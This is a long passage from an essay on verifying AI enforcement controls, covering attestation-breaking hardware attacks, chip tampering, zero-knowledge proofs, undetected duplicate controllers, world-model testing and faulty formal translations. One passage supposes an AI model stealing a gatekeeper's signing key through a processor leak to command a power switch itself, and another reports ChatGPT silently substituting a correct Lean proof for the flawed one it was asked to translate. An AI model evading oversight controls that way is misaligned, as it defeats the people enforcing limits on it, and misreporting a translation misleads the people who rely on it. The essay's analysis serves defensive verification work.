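Researchers have broken the hardware behind attestation repeatedly since 2025. They did so on real server processors, and mostly without expensive equipment.

| Attack | Disclosed | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Physical access and a device costing under €50 | Extracts protected data from Intel and AMD servers |
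| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Physical access and equipment costing under $1,000 | Extracts the keys with which Intel machines sign reports |
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Control of the server's software | Forges AMD attestation reports |
| Milan key extraction | May 2026 | Software only | Extracts the secret behind the signing keys of one generation of AMD chips |
| Mior | September 2026 | Control of the server's software | Forges AMD attestation reports |
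| DDRop | September 2026 | One brief visit and $159 in parts | Forges Intel attestation reports |

The device used in Battering RAM can operate without leaving a trace, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers developed it with colleagues in Birmingham. SecurityWeek reports that the team's earlier attack on AMD's protections needed only $10 of equipment. TEE.fail took about three minutes to carry out, according to an account Schneier reprinted, and defeated the latest protections of Intel, AMD and Nvidia. Its developers extracted keys from fully updated Intel machines.

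DDRop is the attack most relevant to enforcement. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) started a machine with a program of their choosing and obtained a valid, signed report that it was running somebody else's trusted program. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes it as the first attack to tamper with an up-to-date machine of this type instead of only reading data from it. An outsider who checked such a report from the limiter would find the right fingerprint, a fresh random number and a genuine signature.

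Chip makers mostly consider physical attacks outside their responsibility. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigation for the same reason, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* responds similarly to an attack that De Meulemeester and others reported. AMD has made at least one exception, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, which offers updates against another physical attack that the company also considers outside its responsibility.

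An update probably cannot stop attacks like Battering RAM. The researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that a defence would require fundamentally redesigning memory encryption, which means new chips. Chipmakers can respond to some software attacks with updates, but Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* and *Mior* (2026) describe two successful forgeries on AMD's system within five months. *Mior* reports corrupting the same part of the processor "yet again". The attack in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) is harder to repair, because an update cannot replace a secret fixed in the chip at the factory.

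*TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that servers in tightly guarded data centres are more resistant to the physical attacks, because an attacker must fit a device to the machine. This is a good argument for a bank that rents cloud servers and mainly fears intruders. It is weaker in AI enforcement, where the guards work for the operator, the person outsiders are worried about. The operator also controls the machine's software, can spend unlimited time alone with the machine, and can afford the $159 needed. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data-centre insiders, tampering during delivery and access compelled by governments as possible routes for the attack, and a government that operates the limiter may already have that access.

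Attestation is therefore good evidence against an accidental mix-up or tampering by an outside intruder, but weak evidence against tampering by a determined operator. The second section's invented 0.01 chance that the running system differs from the proven one might be reasonable for a regulator that its public already trusts, but a rival state would have no reason to accept that figure.

Physical safeguards can partly offset the weakness. Outsiders could help install the limiter, seal it in a case, film it continuously and inspect it without notice. Each measure makes the one brief visit riskier for the operator, but outsiders then depend on the seals, the cameras and their own inspectors.

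### From a chip's design to the chip

A chip can be compromised before anyone installs it, because its maker holds the records that make attestation reports believable and a factory can change the circuit. A state that distrusts the country where the factory is located may worry about both.

Inspectors can compare a finished chip with its design, though the inspection destroys the chip. In a 2023 study, Puschner and colleagues photographed four chips under an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which they had hidden 40 discrepancies. They detected 37, and the three they missed were all in the chip with the smallest components. The components in today's AI chips are much smaller. Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that a factory could weaken a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of some transistors, without changing the visible layout.

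Outsiders cannot use a chip they have taken apart to inspect, so they have to infer the condition of the chip they use from others. Suppose the operator supplies 20 chips, and outsiders choose one at random for the limiter and take the other 19 apart. If the operator has tampered with two or more, at least one will be among the 19. If the operator has tampered with exactly one, it has a 1/20 chance of ending up in the limiter. This calculation assumes that inspection reveals all tampering, so it is too optimistic for advanced chips. However, the limiter's counter could run on an old, simple processor that inspectors can examine properly.

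AI models need advanced chips. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes research in which attackers made chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers by hacking the hardware they run on. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is adding defences to some of its chips against tampering from the back of the silicon. These defences protect the inside of the chip, whereas the devices in Battering RAM and DDRop sit between the processor and its memory.

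### Proving each output

Zero-knowledge proofs could let outsiders check an AI model's output without trusting the machine that computed it. (Physicists have proposed related methods for inspecting nuclear warheads without learning how they work.) The operator first commits to the model's parameters, W, by publishing a short string C that he computes from W and a random number r. The string reveals nothing about W, and the operator cannot later pretend that it came from different parameters. Whenever the model f receives an input x and gives an output y, the operator publishes a proof of this statement:

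∃W, r: C = Commit(W, r) ∧ f(W, x) = y

In words, the operator knows parameters that match the commitment, and the model with those parameters gives y when its input is x.

The outsider can check the proof far faster than he could repeat the calculation. One common method turns all the steps of the calculation into equations between polynomials, expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 7. If the operator has cheated at any step, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so the outsider tests them at a single random point. With a degree of a trillion and about 10⁷⁷ points to choose from, the chance of missing the difference is less than one in 10⁶⁰. Cryptographic techniques let him do this without seeing the polynomials. He still has to trust the mathematical assumptions behind the cryptography and the checking program,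 which can have bugs like any other proof checker.

Most of these systems calculate with whole numbers, so developers first round the network's parameters, and the proof applies to the rounded network. Whole-number arithmetic is exact, so the calculation avoids the rounding errors that attackers exploited in other kinds of proofs about networks.

Producing the proofs is slow. *zkLLM* (2024) reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkPyTorch* (2025) reported about 150 seconds for each token, or piece of a word, from a model with eight billion parameters. An ordinary graphics processor produces such a token in perhaps a hundredth of a second, so the proof took on the order of 10,000 times as long. Provers have been getting faster, but the best AI models are probably a hundred or more times larger than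 these.

The limiter could tolerate some delay. Suppose the gatekeeper from the previous section, which waits for ten minutes of scores above 0.9, receives one score per minute. At 15 minutes per proof, one machine would need two and a half hours to prove the ten scores, so the data centre's owner could have the proofs well before the power came back. At one score per second, the same machine would need 150 hours, so the operator would have to divide the work among many machines.

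The owner would learn that the operator had judged his site with the committed model, and could confirm that a competitor's site had faced the same one. Several things would remain uncertain:

- The input may be false. If somebody has tampered with the meter, the operator can prove that the model correctly processed a false reading. A meter can sign its readings, but the signature is no help if the cable bypasses the meter.
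- The committed model may be bad. A backdoor that protects a favoured site is part of W, and the proof confirms that the model used it faithfully.
- The operator may not run the model at all for some sites. To expose this, he would have to publish a proof for every site at every scheduled time, including all the times when nothing happened.
- The operator may ignore the output. Something still has to connect the proven score to the physical switch.

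Rules about AI development raise a harder problem, because outsiders would want proof of how a developer trained a model. In 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step, on 16 images, for a network with ten million parameters. A large language model can have up to a million times as many parameters, and training it takes many thousands of steps, each on millions of tokens. Proving a whole training run would be far from practical even with much faster methods, so most proposals check samples of the run instead.

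### Later updates

All this evidence concerns one version of a program, and operators have to update programs. If the limiter's proof had depended on the Lean bug behind the false Collatz disproof, people would have wanted a new proof and perhaps a new program within days. Letting the operator update the limiter freely would make it only as trustworthy as the operator, but if nobody could update it, its faults could never be fixed.

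In June 2026, *Your Ryzen CPU used to encrypt your RAM* (Constantin, 2026) reported that an AMD update had silently switched off memory encryption on some consumer processors. AMD would not explain why. A few days later, it said it would restore the feature in July after "valuable community feedback" (Roach, 2026, *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*). Outsiders had noticed the change and complained, but the update had already reached users. It changed a layer that a proof about an application would assume to be working.

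The limiter could refuse any update that lacks a valid proof, as a self-modifying system could in the second section. That protects lines (1) and (2) only as long as the operator cannot also replace the specification or the checker. Changing either could require signatures from several parties, such as the regulator, the data centres' owners and a foreign inspectorate. The log could also publish every update a week before it takes effect, which would give people time to examine it. However, if an update repairs a security flaw, attackers can use that week to find the flaw by studying the repair.

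An operator who knows of a flaw in an earlier release could reinstall it and still produce a truthful attestation report, because every past release was once in the log with a valid proof. Outsiders should therefore check that a fingerprint belongs to the current release, and treat a withdrawn release as if it had never been listed.

### Undeclared systems

No evidence about the limiter can show that it is the only system able to cut the power. The proof and the attestation report concern one system, a. Outsiders care about a broader statement:

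∀x: CanCut(x) → Obeys(x)

The operator must show that every system that can cut the power obeys the rule. If he installs a second switch further up the line, with its own controller and no published rule, his proofs about the first controller remain true but don't make the data centre's owner any safer.

Apple's users face a mild version of this problem. Stan reports in *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (2026) that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and runs on Nvidia chips. Oakley, quoted by Tsai, observed that Siri's transcripts don't make clear whether Apple's own servers or its secure system in Google's cloud handled a request. A user might therefore correctly verify one system when the other had handled the request.

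For electricity, physical inspection can narrow the gap, because power has to travel through cables. The owner can trace the wiring on his own site and ask the grid company about the rest. He might also record every interruption and compare the record with the limiter's signed log. An interruption with no matching entry would show that something other than the limiter had cut the power, possibly a storm. Computing is much easier to hide than a power line, so the same gap is wider when states want to know whether a rival is secretly training an AI model.

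### Proposals for international agreements

Researchers who design verification for international AI agreements have paid more attention to undeclared systems than to proofs. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed an early scheme in which AI chips would occasionally save a record of the parameters held in their memory, and developers would keep a transcript of every large training run. Inspectors would take a sample of chips and rerun parts of the transcripts to check whether the results match the chips' records.

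The sample can be small. If a forbidden training run used one per cent of the registered chips, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. But a chip that is missing from the register cannot be selected, so Shavit also wanted authorities to track chips from the factory onwards. He presented the scheme as a set of narrower technical problems for researchers, some of which were still open.

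*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to find unauthorised data centres, ranging from satellite images, energy monitoring and whistleblowers to inspections of chip factories, and how a state might evade each one. A state could, for example, spread its chips over many small sites to make them less conspicuous.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six would miss it one time in 64. In practice, a government that controls the sites, the staff and inspectors' visas could weaken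 several layers at once.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could "eventually" verify compliance this way. They write that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them, and that states could not rely on the system without significant research progress. The following year's attacks mostly hit the first layer, the security features inside chips. These attacks make the monitoring devices more important, because two rival states could build those devices together from simple parts that both can inspect.

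## Engineering tests: comparing the world model with the world

Even if a machine is certain to run the proven program, the proof of line (2) still depends on the assumption that power returns within one hour of the limiter's command. The proof does not establish this assumption, so only observation can test it.

Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrates this with a bouncing ball. Someone could take a computer file containing a proved model of the ball, rename it "car" and run the proof again. The proof would still succeed, but it would not make any car safer. The model is also wrong about balls. It assumes that they lose no energy when they bounce, which anyone can refute by watching a real ball rise less high on its second bounce.

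Tests can refute a model more conclusively than they can support it. If power takes two hours to return even once, the limiter's assumption is false. If engineers test the switch 300 times and power always returns within the hour, they can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 300 chips in the last section. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests with no failures, and the result would still apply only to conditions like those of the tests.

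### Unsafe advice from ACAS X

The American aviation regulator developed ACAS X, a system to prevent collisions between aircraft. When another aircraft comes too close, the system advises the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid doing one or the other. The advice comes from a very large table of scores, which a computer optimised in advance to make collisions unlikely without disturbing pilots too often.

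Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked the table in collaboration with its developers. It was too large for a direct proof, so they took a detour:

1. They wrote a world model of two aircraft approaching each other. In the model, a pilot who receives advice reacts within a few seconds and then changes her vertical speed at no less than a certain rate.
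2. For each piece of advice, they worked out a "safe region". This contains every combination of positions and speeds from which the advice, if followed, keeps the aircraft at least 500 feet apart horizontally or 100 feet apart vertically.
3. They proved with a theorem prover that the safe regions are correct in the model.
4. They compared the regions with the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 points of its grid.

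With a three-second reaction time, the table gave advice that fell outside the safe region at about 15 billion points (2.3 per cent of the total), even though safe advice was available.

In one case, a pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute towards an aircraft that is 1,200 feet above her and descending at the same rate. They are 4,000 feet apart horizontally and closing at 180 feet per second, so they will pass each other in about 22 seconds. If neither changes course, she will by then be about 1,000 feet above the other aircraft. But the table advises her not to climb. She levels off in about six seconds, after gaining 155 feet. The other aircraft descends 1,111 feet, to 89 feet above her original height, and they pass less than 70 feet apart. Jeannin and colleagues traced the fault largely to how the table estimated horizontal timing, and the developers began to improve it.

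The figure of 15 billion overstates the danger, because ACAS X can correct its advice a few seconds later. When *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the model to allow for corrections, the count fell to between about 30 million and 900 million, depending on the assumptions about pilots. The developers' own simulations had also revealed one of the faults, so proof was not the only way to find it.

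The study compared the table with an idealised model in which neither aircraft turns, the other aircraft never changes its vertical speed, and the sensors make no errors. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions weaken the guarantee. Real encounters have broken such assumptions. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after an air traffic controller and the older collision-avoidance system gave conflicting instructions. A model in which pilots always follow the system's advice within five seconds does not account for a controller who tells them to do the opposite.

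Researchers have since relaxed some of the assumptions. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot makes her own decisions and may make matters worse, perhaps out of confusion.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Engineers cannot test every situation in advance, but they can keep comparing the model with the world after deployment. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives a method for deriving the right comparison from the proved model. The ground robot described two sections ago used a monitor built by this method.

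The running example is a water tank that must not overflow. Let x be the water level, m the maximum level and f the flow into the tank, which is negative when the tank drains. A controller chooses the flow at least once every ε seconds. The model allows any flow from −1 litre per second up to (m − x)/ε, the fastest inflow that cannot overfill the tank before the next decision. The proof shows that every run of this model keeps the level between 0 and m.

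To derive the check, the theorem prover turns to a different question, namely whether at least one run of the model leads from the last measurement to the present one. It solves the model's equations and simplifies the result as far as it can in advance. What remains is arithmetic on measured values:

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, and x′ = x + f·t, and 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, and x ≥ 0, and x′ ≥ 0

Here x′ is the new level and t is the time since the last decision. Nobody could prove these steps beforehand, because they depend on what happens. The measurements supply them for the run in progress.

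Suppose the tank holds 10 litres and contains 8, and the controller decides every four seconds. The highest permitted inflow is then 0.5 litres per second. If the controller chooses 0.25, the tank should contain 9 litres four seconds later. If the sensor shows 9.4, an alarm that detects only overflow would not sound. But no run of the model reaches 9.4 litres at the chosen inflow, so the monitor switches control to a fallback, which might close the inlet.

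Mitsch and Platzer proved that the system is in a safe state as long as every pair of consecutive measurements passes the check. Once a pair fails, the fallback is the best available attempt, but it is guaranteed to work only if the world departs from the model by no more than a known amount. For example, if a leaking valve could add at most 0.1 litres per second, a further check can limit the chosen inflow to 0.4 litres per second, so that even the worst leak cannot overfill the tank before the next decision.

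The check also needs to tolerate some sensor error, because a perfectly strict monitor would constantly trigger the fallback. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors show only part of what is happening.

A monitor for the power limiter would check that power actually returns within an hour of the command. Since the limiter sends the command after 23 hours, the monitor would detect a stuck switch just as the 24 hours ran out. A regulator would do better to require an earlier command, to leave time for a repair crew.

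The monitor also compares only the quantities in the model. If a site runs partly on a generator that the meter does not measure, every reading will match the model and the site will pass indefinitely.

### What the processor models left out

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, which together affected almost every modern processor. The attacks exploited behaviour that the standard mathematical models of processors left out. Most proofs about software rely on these models. They describe what each instruction computes, but not how long it takes or what the processor does while it waits.

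Modern processors save time by guessing. One form of Spectre works as follows:

1. A program checks that a requested position lies inside a list before it reads that position. The attacker first makes many valid requests, so that the processor comes to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker requests a position beyond the end of the list, where a secret is stored. While the check is still under way, the processor goes ahead, reads the secret and uses its value to decide which of 256 places in memory to fetch next.
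3. The check fails, and the processor discards the results. But the place it fetched remains in the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data.
4. The attacker measures how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the secret value.

A correct proof in the standard model could show that this program never reads beyond the end of the list, yet the secret would still leak. The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, had stated in advance that their proof of confidentiality did not cover leaks through timing, but someone who relied on the word "confidentiality" might have missed this exclusion. A monitor like Mitsch and Platzer's would not have helped, because the models contained no timings to compare with measurements.

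Researchers have since built models that include guessing and caches. Attacks such as Foreshadow (2018), ZombieLoad (2019) and Downfall (2023) have exposed leaks in other hidden parts of the processor. Engineers learn from each discovery what to add to the model, but not how much is still missing.

This could matter for the limiter if, as the last section suggested, the power switch obeys only commands signed with the gatekeeper's secret key. An AI model running on the same processor might read the key through a leak of this kind and then command the switch itself. The proof of line (1) would still hold for the gatekeeper, since the gatekeeper would have had no part in the power cut. Engineers could avoid this by giving the gatekeeper its own simple processor that never guesses. That would change the machine to fit the world model, which is often easier than changing the world model to fit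 the machine.

### Proving a bound for many models at once

When engineers are unsure which model is right, they can require a proof that covers a whole set of them. If 𝓜 is the set and δ the highest acceptable probability of failure, the theorem becomes:

∀M in 𝓜: P(violation in model M) ≤ δ

The guarantee then holds if any model in the set is accurate, even if nobody knows which one. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend combining two ways of handling uncertainty. The model includes probabilities where engineers know them, as they may for equipment faults. When the probabilities are unknown, as with most human behaviour, the model lists everything a person might do and the proof has to cover the worst case, so the modellers don't have to predict what people will do.

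Suppose the limiter's developers do not know which of three kinds of switch a site has. Power returns within one hour with a motorised switch, in two to three hours with a hand-operated one, and in six to eight hours with one that needs a specialist crew. To satisfy line (2) in all three models, the limiter has to send its command after 16 hours instead of 23. The site's owner gets power back sooner than the rule requires, and the regulator loses up to seven hours of enforcement.

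Suppose someone adds a fourth model, in which the switch breaks and a replacement takes 30 hours to arrive. No command can then guarantee that power returns within 24 hours, so the gatekeeper must refuse every cut, which makes the limiter useless. The limiter can operate again if the specification allows a one-in-1,000 chance of late restoration and records show that one switch in 2,000 breaks this way. But records cannot provide a probability for sabotage, so a regulator who fears it must still assume the worst case.

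The ACAS X study measured the same trade-off. Assuming that pilots respond immediately, Jeannin and colleagues found about 11.0 billion situations in which they could not prove any advice safe. The number rose to 14.2 billion when they allowed pilots five seconds to respond and let them climb or descend sharply in the meantime.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) shows how a system can regain some freedom of action. The system starts with a set of models and takes only actions that are safe in all of them. It drops a model whenever an observation contradicts it, and it can choose actions that are likely to rule models out. For the limiter, a single trial in which power returns after 40 minutes would rule out the models in which the switch is hand-operated or needs a crew, and the limiter could go back to waiting 23 hours.

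All of this depends on at least one model in the set being accurate. Before 2018, engineers could have proved a program secure in every processor model they had, and a Spectre attack could still have leaked its secrets.

### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

A switch is relatively easy to model because it has only a few ways to fail. Critics of guaranteed safety doubt that anyone can model the things people fear most from AI, such as new diseases and mass manipulation. Biology and the social sciences have no complete set of rules for predicting what will happen. Even with such rules, modellers would need detailed data about the starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's immune system or the beliefs of the people who will read a false story.

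In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. He would rather researchers spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why. His main example is a proposal by the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove their products safe for humans, which he compares to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

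Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, had offered several replies to such doubts. One is that current theories of physics appear to be completely accurate in the conditions that matter for today's AI systems, so a model proved to be a sound simplification of physics would be trustworthy. They admit that the computation would be immense. Predictions would also require data about the starting conditions, which the laws of physics do not provide.

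However, a proof does not always require a detailed simulation. The proof about Platzer's ball relies on the conservation of energy. If the ball starts at rest from height H, and x is its height, v its speed and g the strength of gravity, then

2gx = 2gH − v²

at every moment. Since v² is never negative, x can never exceed H, however often the ball bounces. If one replaces the equals sign with "≤", the argument also covers real balls, which lose energy. So the wider and more realistic model supports the same conclusion at no extra cost. Engineers can look for facts like this, and can design machines so that such facts exist. Nobody has found anything comparable for a human body or an electorate.

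They can also choose narrower requirements. A DNA synthesis machine could provably reject every sequence on a published list of dangerous ones, and the proof would involve no biology. Biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list, and the machine would still make dangerous sequences that nobody had thought of. Line (1) is just as narrow. It needs no world model, but it guarantees nothing about dangerous AI.

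Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models of the world are possible. This seems to me a weak argument for guarantees if the model exists only inside the AI system and people cannot audit it. Also, an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, whereas a proof of safety has to cover every plan.

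Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least requires writing them down. Outsiders can then dispute the assumption that power returns within an hour. That is a good reason to publish a model, though it does not make the model accurate. Hatfield-Dodds could fairly answer that a plain list of what might go wrong also makes assumptions visible, and more people can read it.

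*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the ACAS X proof took people hundreds of hours, and presents a method that derives such safe regions automatically. Since AI models can now write very long proofs quickly, it is no longer plausible to object that proofs about realistic systems take too much labour or must wait for superhuman AI. Faster proofs also make it practical to cover many world models instead of one, and to prove everything again whenever somebody corrects a model.

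But a faster prover does not make the premises true. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reworks the ACAS X theorem, still describes the earlier models as safe under assumptions about things such as the pilot's reaction time. Somebody has to observe pilots to find out how quickly they react. AI can help design such studies and suggest what a world model has left out, but observations of biology and society remain slow, expensive and incomplete.

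### When people adapt to the model

The proposal depends on publishing the rule and the model, so a data centre's owner can learn how the limiter works. The owner may have a strong reason to defeat it, whereas a pilot who learns how ACAS X works has no reason to defeat that system.

People may adapt even without hostile intentions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. If other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, that record no longer supports the conclusion that the car will fail less than once in a million miles.

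In enforcement, the change may begin on the day of publication. Suppose the regulator chose ten minutes for line (1) because, in past data, shorter peaks in power use came from equipment starting up. An owner who reads the rule can run his site at 150 per cent of the limit for 599 seconds, drop to the limit for one second, and repeat. The counter never reaches 600, let alone the 3,600 at which line (3) would require a cut, so the limiter never cuts his power. The proofs remain valid, and the data were accurate when the regulator collected them.

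A more basic problem is that the regulator measures electricity but cares about computation. Suppose it set the limit at the power a site would need to train a dangerous model within a year. If new chips perform twice as many calculations with the same energy, a site can do that training at half the limit. Even if the meter is accurate and nobody has tampered with it, a reading below the limit no longer rules out that training.

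Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". As an invented example, suppose that before the rule exists, 50 sites are training forbidden models, and 45 of them use more power than the planned limit. The regulator would conclude that the meter will catch 90 per cent of violations. After the rule is published, 40 of those 45 owners find ways to stay below the limit. The meter now catches only 5 of the 50 sites, or 10 per cent, and the readings suggest that nearly everyone has started to comply.

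So the regulator cannot use data from before the rule to estimate the chance that its world model is wrong, such as the 0.02 in the second section's sum. It can instead assume the worst about how owners will behave and prove that the limiter works whatever they do. That covers adaptation as long as the model includes every action available to them, but it brings back the trade-off with usefulness. If owners might do forbidden training at any level of power, the only power limit that guarantees they don't is switching every site off.

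The regulator can also keep testing the link between power and computation. Inspectors could visit some sites, measure both, and revise the limit when the ratio changes. They should choose the sites at random, because an owner who expects a visit can comply just for that day. Unlike a fixed threshold, a random schedule remains almost as effective when everyone knows the rule behind it. If every site has a 5 per cent chance of an inspection each month, an owner who breaks the rule for a year has a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one visit, even if he has studied the published model carefully.

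## Studies of readers and translators: whether the specification says what people think it says

The owner who runs his site above the limit for 599 seconds, drops to the limit for one second and repeats will never trigger the power limiter. Many people who had read the rule in English would have expected it to catch him. "Above the licensed limit for ten minutes" can mean ten minutes without a break, as in line (1), or ten minutes in total. On the second reading, the regulator also has to choose a period over which to count, such as an hour:

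(1′) ∀t: Cut(t) → (m(s) > L for at least 10 minutes in total between t − 60 min and t)

After 601 seconds the owner's meter has given 600 readings above the limit, so (1′) allows a cut, but the gatekeeper's counter stands at 1, so (1) forbids it. The two versions also disagree about a more innocent site, where cooling pumps push the power over the limit for two minutes in every ten, or 12 minutes in an hour. If the site's owner had understood the rule as (1) and the limiter enforced (1′), it could cut his power when he believed he had broken no rule, and the proof would still be valid.

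A specification can fail because its formal text doesn't match what the regulator intended, or because outsiders misunderstand it even when it does match.

### Formal statements in mathematics

A formal statement can differ from what people think it says even in mathematics, where experts usually agree about what a theorem is supposed to state. On the Xena Project blog, Kevin Buzzard gives a short Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, although Lean accepts it as well-formed.

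Anyone who tried to prove this version would discover the mistake, but only because the statement claims too much. If the author had excluded 0 but accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4, the statement would be true and far easier to prove than the real theorem, and Lean would accept the proof. An enforcement specification is more likely to claim too little, because an operator who needs a proof has a reason to weaken the statement.

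Buzzard also looked at the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026. In about 38 of them (13 per cent), the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but the main result in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who hears that a paper "comes with Lean code" may assume that the code covers the main theorem.

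Even when the code states the right theorem, confirming that it does can take a lot of reading. The company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement takes a few lines but depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the list's 26 exceptional groups. He considers the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. This makes sense for a classification, because leaving out a group would make the theorem false. A proof would be poor evidence that line (1) is right, because line (1) stays provable if somebody leaves out a requirement.

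### Translation by AI models

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, examined how AI models translate ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. In one test they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a correct proof instead. The fact that Lean accepted the translation was therefore no evidence that the original argument was correct.

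Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. For example, an estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five. They object to treating the Lean code as a check of the written proof, but take no position on whether the written proof is correct. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem.

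This kind of mismatch does little harm to an outsider, who mostly needs to know that the theorem about the limiter is true. But if the operator also publishes a plain-language account of why the limiter is safe, the checked proof does not show that the account is correct.

Their main theorem is about translating statements. Suppose a textbook defines N as the smallest natural number n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, where p is some polynomial. It then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the statement is meaningful only if N exists, so a faithful translator would first have to find out whether it does. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this for every polynomial p, even with the help of an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program finishes.

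The proof uses the known result that such equations can simulate computer programs. For any program, there is a polynomial p whose equation has a solution for n exactly when the program finishes on input n. N then exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Ruling that out requires knowing that the program finishes on every input, which is harder than knowing whether it finishes on a single input. More elaborate definitions make the problem harder still, without limit.

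Lean gives no warning when N does not exist, because its function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. With the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, for example, every n has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N does not exist. A Lean version can still set N to 0 and r to 1, and the remark passes.

Like Rice's theorem, the result concerns a procedure that must work for every possible text. But a regulator has only one rule to translate and can reword it if the translation is difficult. The paper also uses "ambiguity" for a definition that may refer to nothing, whereas (1) and (1′) are both well defined.

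A more practical problem is that line (1) refers to the meter reading at every second, so the formal text needs a default value for the seconds when the meter is broken. If the developers use zero, a broken meter prevents every power cut. If they repeat the last reading, a meter that fails during a brief peak will let the limiter cut the power ten minutes later. The English rule doesn't settle which is right, and few readers would think to ask.

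Impossible assumptions can also make a false claim provable. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a case in which researchers gave an AI translator the false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the right answer is 45). The translator made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. An operator could hide a similar contradiction in the limiter's world model. Outsiders can guard against this by asking for a sample run that satisfies all the assumptions.

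Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but they also cite academic measurements. In one study, Lean accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's statements of graduate-level mathematics, but only 60.5 per cent were faithful to the original. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications. Meta relied mainly on such judges when it announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote a reader who examined one of the books. Meta's paper counted 56 per cent of its target statements as translated, but he could not find one without a fatal error. He could check the translations because they were public and he knew the subject.

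### Translation of legal rules

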